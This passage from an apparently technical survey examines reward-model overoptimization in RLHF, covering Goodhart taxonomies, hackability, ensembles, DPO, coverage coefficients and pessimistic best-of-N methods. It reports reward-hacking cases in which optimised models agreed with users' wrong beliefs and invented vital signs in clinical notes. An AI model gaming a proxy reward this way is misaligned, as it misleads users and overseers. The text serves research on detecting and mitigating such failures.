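In the October 2022 version, Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to the taxonomy. They interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and they expect extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for β. In their example of an extremal effect, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that further length no longer helps. They expect causal effects to look like regressional ones in their data. They expect no adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

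For best-of-n, the Gaussian model gives some support to the interpretation of α. The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution is nearly proportional to d, with a ratio of 1.28 at n = 2 and 1.34 at n = 10,000. The true reward in that model is therefore almost linear in d, with k times the slope of the proxy reward. One could test this by estimating k from unselected responses and comparing it with the ratio of the two slopes, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a test.

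The interpretation is weaker for reinforcement learning because that law has no straight section near the origin. Its α also depends on which policy has d = 1, which changes with the units of KL divergence. Switching from nats to bits adds about 0.18 to the ratio α/β, whereas in the best-of-n law a change of units only rescales each coefficient.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's calculation for iterated RLHF, in which developers periodically collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If m rounds each cover a distance of d/m and the coefficients stay the same, the predicted gold score is

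R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log m)

Gao and colleagues infer that iteration does not affect the Goodhart effects captured by α. But the formula can also be written as the original law with α increased by β log m and β unchanged, so it can't establish which effect became smaller.

The nearly constant α for reinforcement learning is also hard to reconcile with the Gaussian model. In that model, a less noisy proxy gives a steeper rise in true reward, so α should increase as reward models improve. Either reward models a thousand times larger were no less noisy in this sense, or α measures something else.

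The interpretation of β is less well supported. β falls as reward models grow, which would make sense if larger models were more robust outside their training data. But the experiments did not separate responses that resembled the training data from those that didn't, so they could not show that the unfamiliar ones caused the decline.

Garrabrant's original post contains a model that could have linked extremal Goodhart to best-of-n more directly, but Gao and colleagues did not use it. The model draws many points from two correlated normal variables, the proxy value and the true value, keeps only those inside a large circle, and selects the one with the highest proxy value. With variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5, the average true value is about 2.4 at a proxy value of 3 and about 2.6 at 4. It then drops to 1.3 at 4.8 and to zero at 5, because the only point in the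 circle with a proxy value of 5 has a true value of zero. As the proxy value approaches 5, the circle's boundary affects the true value more than the correlation does.

A curve that rises and then falls is weak evidence for any particular cause. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the expected true reward has a single turning point for best-of-n and similar methods, but that point can be a minimum instead of a maximum. Wang and colleagues cite work on these methods as showing that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more accurate in saying that an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement.

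In the forum discussion, another reader objected to the interpretation of the coefficients because they saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. The author who replied thought that some regressional effects could be separated cleanly but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry". The 2023 conference version keeps the regressional identity and the interpretation of α, but omits the discussion of the other three effects and the claim about β.

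### Proxies that leave something out

Gao and colleagues also compare their results with a theory of incomplete objectives from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the theory's model, a person values several attributes of the world, but limited resources restrict how high they can all be. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

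Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, the true utility is 16. Raising revenue and engagement to 5 while diversity and well-being fall to 5 brings the true utility to its maximum of 20. Raising revenue and engagement further, to 7, reduces the other two to 1 and returns the true utility to 16. The proxy is highest when diversity and well-being are zero, and the true utility is then about 14.1.

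The damage is limited here because pushing an attribute below zero would use resources again. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy in that model eventually pushes the true utility below any chosen level, provided two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above each level of utility must form a compact set. Roughly, the second condition means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility as the attribute grows.

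The result holds for any optimisation method that eventually maximises the proxy. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids the guaranteed loss. A person can also secure steady improvement by regularly changing the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. These regular changes to the proxy resemble iterated RLHF.

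Gao and colleagues say that the theory's toy examples produce curves very similar to their own, and they suggest that a reward model may likewise fail to depend on relevant features. The resemblance is mainly in shape. They did not identify any relevant features that their reward models didn't depend on, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not involve KL divergence, so it can't predict either coefficient. The loss in the experiments also has a limit, although both fitted laws imply that it doesn't. With a maximum response length there are only finitely many responses, so one of them has the lowest gold score.

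### A section for the taxonomy, a citation for the definition

The October 2022 paper gives the Goodhart taxonomy a full section, with a subsection for each effect. It cites Skalse and colleagues once, in a list of theoretical models of Goodhart's law and reward hacking, and never uses their term "hackable". Their definition would have fit its data well, since any two policies on the part of a curve where the gold score falls while the proxy score rises show that the two rewards are a hackable pair.

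Gao and colleagues may have cited the definition only once because it was of little use for their experiment. They wanted to know how far they could optimise a proxy before the gold score fell, and hackability does not depend on the amount of optimisation. Having only a month between the two papers may explain the brief mention in October, but it is a less likely reason for the single citation in the conference version nine months later.

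The first studies to measure overoptimization made more use of the taxonomy, but mostly for interpretation. The regressional identity starts from the same equation as Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, but its proof uses only standard facts about probability distributions and doesn't depend on the taxonomy. The studies used neither account in a definition or proof.

The theorists had also borrowed little from one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention the taxonomy in one sentence, as do Skalse and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues pay more attention to the theory of omitted attributes, which they describe as a case where a seemingly valid simplification of the true reward is highly hackable. They note that the theory requires diminishing returns and rising costs, whereas their own theorem applies to any finite MDP.

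## How have later experiments defined overoptimization?

Most experiments since 2022 have based their definition of overoptimization on Gao and colleagues' curve. Researchers plot the gold score against the distance from the reference policy, and call the policy overoptimized if the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Some experiments replaced the gold model with another judge, and a few replaced the curve with another statistic, but none of them started from the definition of a hackable pair.

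### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define overoptimization by the same rise and fall. They repeated the gold-model experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

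To reduce overoptimization, they trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still produced a falling gold-score curve when the labels were noisy, but the other two, more conservative rules did not. With reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

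Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't capture this improvement, because the single proxy and the ensemble are both hackable in practice, even though only one of the curves falls. Coste and colleagues cite the definition once, in an appendix where they call overoptimization an instance of reward hacking. They can't have overlooked it, since David Krueger co-wrote both papers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained proxy reward models on human comparisons and scored outputs mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. They identified explicit reward hacking when the larger model's score fell even as the RLHF objective improved. For each task and model size, they trained 25 proxies, from five pretraining runs with five rounds of fine-tuning each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two from different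 pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

The Bradley–Terry model leaves an arbitrary offset in each reward model's scores for a prompt, which becomes a problem when several reward models are combined. If one proxy's scores were all ten points above another's, the lowest score would always come from the second proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the offset by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

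On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with five separately pretrained proxies beat the reference policy 90% of the time according to the larger judge. The rate was 87.3% with five proxies from one pretraining run and 85.3% with a single proxy. But ensembles did not eliminate hacking, because their members shared some errors. After the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason for this, which is that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

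Eisenstein and colleagues also cite Skalse and colleagues only in passing, for the term "reward gaming" and in a list of earlier perspectives. By 2024, plotting gold reward against KL divergence had become a convention. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) does so "following prior work" and reproduces the rise and fall, using one model with several output heads in place of separate proxies.

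### Using the peak as a target, and doing without a reward model

Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained RLHF (2023) uses the peak of the curve to set a target for training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. Developers first train policies with no KL penalty and compare their proxy scores with the gold scores to find a "proxy point", the proxy reward at which training should stop. They then train a new policy to reach that value while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. The method therefore needs a gold score, or some other evaluation of true quality, before the real training run.

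Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar algorithms have no separate reward model. They invert the exact solution of the RLHF objective, so a policy π implies a reward of β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), up to an offset for each prompt. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. To measure a similar effect, they had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with human-written ones and used the win rate in place of the gold score.

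They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, using three algorithms and seven values of β. The win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning law did. The best-of-n law is a quadratic in d, so these data cannot show which of the two laws applies.

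This happens partly because many policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between responses A and B, each response wins one, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Every policy that keeps A and B equally likely then minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives nearly all its probability to a third response, C, that appears in no comparison.

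The 2022 definition covers any two reward functions, so it can be applied to an implied reward. But the implied reward changes at every training step, so there is no fixed proxy to classify. Rafailov and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and Manheim and Garrabrant in a sentence on overfitting, but they use neither account in their analysis.

### How much optimisation the data can support

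Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons behind their proxies but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In their theoretical model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. If Δ is the trained policy's average gain over μ, then

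Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The half of the bound that involves K follows from an entropy inequality, which holds for any distributions P and Q and any function f for which the terms are finite:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^f]

Let P be the joint distribution of the rewards, the comparisons and the chosen response under the trained policy, and let Q be the same distribution under the reference policy. The two differ only in the rule for choosing a response, so KL(P ‖ Q) is at most K. Now set f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under Q the choice ignores the rewards, so R is normal and the last term equals t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

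Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other half holds because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The policy has learned nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them yields an average reward of μ. At best, the policy picks the suitable response with the highest reward among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. For example, with σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data limit the gain to 4.17. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit to 4.33.

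Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. They use the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K suitable ones at random and keeps the best. For large K and M, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

This theory explains why gains level off, but not why the gold score falls. The proxy in the construction is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward for every policy that relies on the same data. Therefore, allowing more KL divergence can never reduce the best policy's average gold reward. The decline in experiments must come from errors that this ideal proxy does not have.

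Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the exact KL-penalised policy.

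The evidence is strong for a logarithmic law but weaker for the square root. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, growth in proportion to M explained only 57% of the variation, and growth in proportion to √M explained 80%. Log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √log M, and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly a straight line in log M over this range. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The gold scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined, so the law seems to hold somewhat beyond the model's assumptions.

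Their practical advice is to let the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so twice as many comparisons would justify about twice as many draws. Because p is unknown for a real language model, the advice gives a growth rate but not a specific budget. It also concerns where the peak occurs, whereas the reported fits concern its height.

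Aouad and colleagues briefly discuss Skalse and colleagues' notion of unhackable rewards, which they call natural, but they say the equivalence it requires is "a very restrictive condition". They set aside this notion and other work on how overoptimization arises to measure how overoptimization affects performance. Their question comes from the earlier scaling laws, and their proof does not use hackability.

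### Outliers and regret

A gold score is rarely available outside a synthetic experiment, so some researchers look for signs of hacking in the responses themselves. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model with an internal representation trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest, together with an indicator of overoptimization based on that representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the representations of the reference policy's responses. For a new response with representation s, the squared distance is

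D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the reference responses vary little. If those responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as s has dimensions. The test flags a response if a distance at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time. With two dimensions, the cut-off is D² = 9.21. The severity of hacking is the fraction of the trained policy's responses that the test flags.

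In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the fraction of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. They prompted GPT-4 to look for faults such as excessive caution and repetition, and it labelled most of the outliers as hacked. The pattern did not hold reliably in an ordinary reward model's representation. The statistic has no term for true reward, so it would also flag a policy that had found an unusual but better way to answer. They also trained some policies with a penalty on the same distance, which partly explains any low fraction of outliers in those policies. Win rates judged by GPT-4 also improved, and these are better evidence that the penalty helps. They cite neither the 2022 definition nor Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy.

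In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as scoring well with a cheap judge but poorly on the true reward. They measure the damage as regret, which is the J of the best possible policy minus the J of the policy obtained, where J is the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. A policy can improve on the reference policy and still have regret, so this criterion, unlike the curve, does not require a decline.

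They study how to use a small number of expert labels to correct the judge before training. Labelling typical responses works badly if the judge's errors are rare, because they seldom include the responses that optimisation will later favour. Their method, envelope sampling, weights each response by the highest probability it could have after optimisation against any reward close to the judge's. In practice, they can draw responses from a policy already optimised against the judge and accept the less likely ones more often.

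In one test, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% after optimisation against the judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical responses left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. In another test, the judge scored clinical notes for completeness, which rewarded invented vital signs. Each correction used eight labelled notes. After training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the labelled notes were typical, compared with 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

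Dandapanthula and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues among works that they say documented reward hacking after the 2022 scaling laws. Skalse and colleagues' definition is purely theoretical and predates those laws, but the mistake is harmless because the later paper's method doesn't depend on the citation.

### Errors in the gold model

The gold curve cannot show where the gold model itself is wrong. If h is the reward people would give and g is the gold score, then for any policy

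E[h] = E[g] + E[h − g]

The curve plots only the first term on the right. Optimisation can lower the second term without affecting the first, for example if the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers. The gold score can also fall while people would still see an improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with a second judge, a version of the language model PaLM 2 that had not seen the preference data. It revealed more reward hacking than the judge trained on that data, which suggests that the trained judge shared some of the proxies' mistakes. They note that an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues may also understate hacking. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model to guide the policy and another, on separate comparisons, to evaluate it, but both models were pretrained on the same data.

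A general-purpose language model used as an evaluator avoids errors learned from the preference data but may have its own biases. The newest experiments still depend on substitutes for human judgement. Dandapanthula and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to assess the clinical notes because physicians could not review thousands of them, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating a finished system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

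## Why do learning theorists speak of coverage instead of hackability?

The experiments on overoptimization mostly start with a trained reward model and test what happens when a developer optimises it. Learning theorists, who study how much data a learner needs, start earlier, by treating the proxy reward as an estimate of the true reward made from n comparisons. The estimate is accurate for responses like those people compared and unreliable for others, and optimisation does harm when it moves the policy towards responses where the estimate is unreliable.

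The coverage view comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. It raises the practical question of whether overoptimization is unavoidable because the comparisons contain too little information, or whether training methods waste information that the comparisons do contain. The definition of a hackable pair cannot settle this question because it includes neither data nor a training method.

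### Accurate where people compared

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of d known features. They fit the weights to the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. Let gᵢ be the true difference in score between the two responses in comparison i, and ĝᵢ the estimated difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

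(1/n) · Σᵢ (ĝᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ K · (d + log(1/δ)) / n

where K depends on the range of the rewards. The average error shrinks as n grows, but the average covers only the pairs that people compared.

A greedy policy always gives the response with the highest estimated score. It may therefore pick a response that is unlike any in the data and whose estimated score is far too high. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy's expected loss of true reward is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1.

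Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. They keep every reward function that fits the data well enough, value each policy by the least favourable of these functions, and choose the policy with the highest resulting value. Suppose response A has an estimated score of 1 with a margin of error of 0.1, and response B has an estimated score of 1.5 with a margin of 1. The greedy policy picks B, but the pessimistic policy picks A because A is worth at least 0.9 and B may be worth only 0.5. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n. They also prove that, across problems where the data represent the best policy equally well, no method can beat their general bound by more than a constant factor.

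They say that Gao and colleagues had already observed the greedy policy's failure in experiments, but the match is loose. The theorem compares a policy that fully maximises the estimate with the best possible policy, whereas the experiments traced gradual optimisation.

Exact pessimism is hard to compute when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF can serve as a substitute because it keeps the policy near the data, but later work disputes this.

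### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well data from the reference policy represent another policy π by the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The coverage coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same response, one with a reference probability of 1%, has a coefficient of 100. The coefficient can also be written in terms of the chi-squared divergence as C(π) = 1 + 2 · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref), where D_χ² is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy.

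This particular coefficient matters because it controls how far an error can grow when the policy changes. Let Δ(x, y) be the absolute error of the reward model on a response, and let ε² be the average of Δ² under the reference policy. We can write the average error under π as an average under π_ref and then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_π[Δ] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · Δ] ≤ √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] · √E_ref[Δ²] = √C(π) · ε

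The last step holds because averaging (π/π_ref)² under π_ref is the same as averaging π/π_ref under π. Comparisons don't determine the offset in each prompt's scores, so Huang and colleagues apply the same argument to differences in score between a response from π and one from π_ref. The bound is useful only if ε is finite, and a heavy-tailed error can make it infinite.

A small KL divergence does not limit the error in the same way. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on a single response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, and exact on all others. Then ε is 0.001. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has an average error of 0.1, a hundred times larger than ε. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 1.06 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000, and √10,000 × 0.001 equals the average error of 0.1.

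Theorists use the coefficient to state two kinds of guarantee. Let J be the expected true reward, π̂ the trained policy, and π* any policy we would like to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

All-policy: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √(max_π C(π) / n)

Single-policy: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √(C(π*) / n)

An all-policy guarantee is useful only if the data represent every policy that training might produce, including bad ones. If one of those policies always gives the one-in-a-million response, the bound requires about a million times as many comparisons as it would for a coefficient of 1. A single-policy guarantee requires good data only for the policy we want to match. Since we can also take π* to be the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1, this guarantee implies that if n is large, training never makes the model much worse than it was at the start.

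### Splitting the regret

Huang and colleagues obtain a single-policy guarantee by penalising chi-squared divergence. A simplified version of their proof shows how. Suppose training finds the policy π̂ that maximises

Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂] − β · C(π)

Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*), the regret satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the training objective undervalues π*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, it is at most ε√C(π*) + βC(π*). Huang and colleagues use the term "bias" for βC(π*), the part due to the penalty.

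The second bracket is the amount by which the objective overvalues the trained policy, which they call overoptimization error. It is at most ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂). However far the policy moves, this expression cannot exceed ε²/(4β), because beyond some distance the penalty grows faster than the possible error. The total is therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/(4β)

and C(π̂) has disappeared. Choosing β = ε/(2√C(π*)) makes the right-hand side 2ε√C(π*). As ε shrinks like 1/√n, this is a single-policy guarantee. With a KL penalty the cancellation fails, since the possible error can be large while the KL divergence is small.

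The best β depends on C(π*), which developers don't know. They can still set β proportional to 1/√n and get a guarantee for every π* at once, but the bound then grows with C(π*) rather than its square root. The constants also grow exponentially with the range of the true reward, as they do in earlier analyses of the Bradley–Terry model.

### One line of code

The new method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), replaces DPO's implied reward, β · log(π/π_ref), with

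β · (π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref))

and limits how large a difference between two implied rewards can count in training. The added ratio comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the formula for the implied reward then breaks down.

The change penalizes large ratios more heavily. Raising a response to 1,000 times its reference probability corresponds to an increase in implied reward of 6.9β under DPO and about 1,006β under χPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty allows ratios of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, whereas the new penalty limits them to roughly ten.

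### Four responses and ten comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. For n = 10, the reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ 5% of the time each, and a₃ 40% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a₁, 0.5 for a₀, and 0 for a₂ and a₃. The learner knows that the reward function is either this one or a version with the rewards of a₁ and a₂ swapped.

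Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and the chance that none of them is a₁ or a₂ is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. Suppose the learner picks the wrong one, so that a₂ looks best. No method could reliably identify a₁ from such data, but one might still hope to match the policy that always gives a₀, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2 and earns 0.5.

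The table gives the probabilities of a₀ and a₂ when each method optimises this same wrong reward, and the regret relative to always giving a₀.

| β | DPO: a₀ | DPO: a₂ | DPO: regret | χPO: a₀ | χPO: a₂ | χPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.47 | 72% | 26% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 53% | 0.28 | 70% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.17 | 59% | 9% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 58% | 10% | 0.17 | 55% | 7% | 0.18 |

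With β = 0.1, the apparent advantage of 0.5 that a₂ has over a₀ multiplies its odds relative to a₀ by e⁵, or about 148, under DPO. This more than offsets the ten-to-one odds in favor of a₀ under the reference policy. The probabilities of a₀ and a₃ both fall, although they are the only responses in the data. Huang and colleagues link this to reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. Under χPO, a₂ rises only to about five times its reference probability, and a₀ becomes more likely than under the reference policy.

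With only ten comparisons, neither method matches a₀ closely. Even with the best β, regret is about 0.16 for DPO and 0.13 for χPO. DPO can still achieve low regret in the one-prompt example for large n if each rare response has a reference probability of 1/(2n). Its regret stays large if β is at most 1/(2 log n), but falls roughly like 1/√n if β = 1/log n.

To show that no β works, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which a₀ is only slightly better than the alternatives. A β large enough to avoid a₂ on the original prompt is too large for the policy to learn this small difference. For every β, DPO's regret is at least a constant divided by log n, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. χPO's regret falls like 1/√n. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving 1/log n requires squaring their number.

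They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO's win rate fell to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. With β = 0.005, χPO stayed above 50%, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four. χPO was therefore much less sensitive to poor settings, but hardly better than well-tuned DPO.

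### Too many draws

Audrey Huang and a different group of co-authors then applied the same ideas to best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025). Let N be the number of draws, since n already counts comparisons. The paper takes the reward model as given and fixes its root-mean-square error ε on responses from the reference policy.

Best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely as before, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, its average error is at most ε√N. If reward percentiles are spread evenly, the coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2 for large N. At N = 1,000, the coefficient is about 500, although the KL divergence is only 5.9 nats.

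For example, suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a worthless response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 times. Best-of-100 returns that response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large N, there is a problem on which a policy with good coverage does well but best-of-N has a regret of at least ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

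With few draws, however, a good response may never appear. Balancing the two risks gives a regret of order ε^(2/3) at best, and they show that best-of-N cannot do better in general. They also show that for any method and a given coverage C, there is a true reward for which the regret is at least ¼ε√C. This lower bound is proportional to ε, so for small ε it is far below the regret of best-of-N.

Their algorithm reaches the limit, up to a constant. It draws N responses, uses their scores to calculate a threshold, and then accepts a response with probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. This approximates the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. The regret is at most of order

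ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/β

for every sufficiently large N. Drawing more responses therefore never pushes performance below a fixed floor, although performance may decline towards that floor if it starts above it. Around 1/β draws are enough when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Imitating a KL penalty in the same way can take about e^(1/β).

In tests on school mathematics problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 made the model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than a single draw, while the pessimistic algorithm made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues used the best β for their algorithm.

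Adam Block co-authored that paper. A year later, in *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argued that its method is too conservative because it penalises every unusual response alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, they treat the response as unfamiliar and subtract a penalty from its score.

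On school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the network's training data, the final accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response reached 22.1%. This supports avoiding unfamiliar responses, but it also suggests that the reward model was of little use on those tasks. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions they describe as somewhat strong.

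### A rate of learning or a property of two rewards

In the four-response example, DPO and χPO optimise the same wrong reward. That reward and the true one are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition, since moving probability from a₁ to a₂ raises one return and lowers the other. The pair is hackable for both methods, every β and every n, so learning theorists can't use hackability to determine how quickly regret falls as data accumulate, or which training methods make it fall faster.

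Skalse and colleagues left open the question of when limited optimisation of a hackable proxy is safe. A single-policy guarantee gives one answer, though it was not presented as one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* cite neither Skalse and colleagues nor Manheim and Garrabrant. *Correcting the Mythos* opens by crediting the observation of reward hacking to Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, and two earlier studies of learned reward functions, by Michaud and colleagues (2020) and Tien and colleagues (2022). For Goodhart's law, Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart and a 2024 work by Weng. Laidlaw and colleagues, who do engage with Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition, also use the chi-squared penalty, applying it to occupancy measures.

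Hackability captures some things that coverage misses. For example, a proxy equal to twice the true reward is unhackable, but its squared error is large, so the bounds allow a large regret.

The more serious gap concerns errors that more data cannot remove. The guarantees for learning from comparisons assume that people's choices follow the true reward and that the learner's set of candidate reward functions contains it. Suppose the people making the comparisons consistently prefer confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers. More comparisons then bring the estimated reward closer to their preferences, including the preference for confident mistakes. Regret measured against those preferences tends to zero, but the learned policy may still do poorly under the designer's true reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition applies directly to this case because it compares the proxy with the true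 reward, regardless of how the proxy arose.

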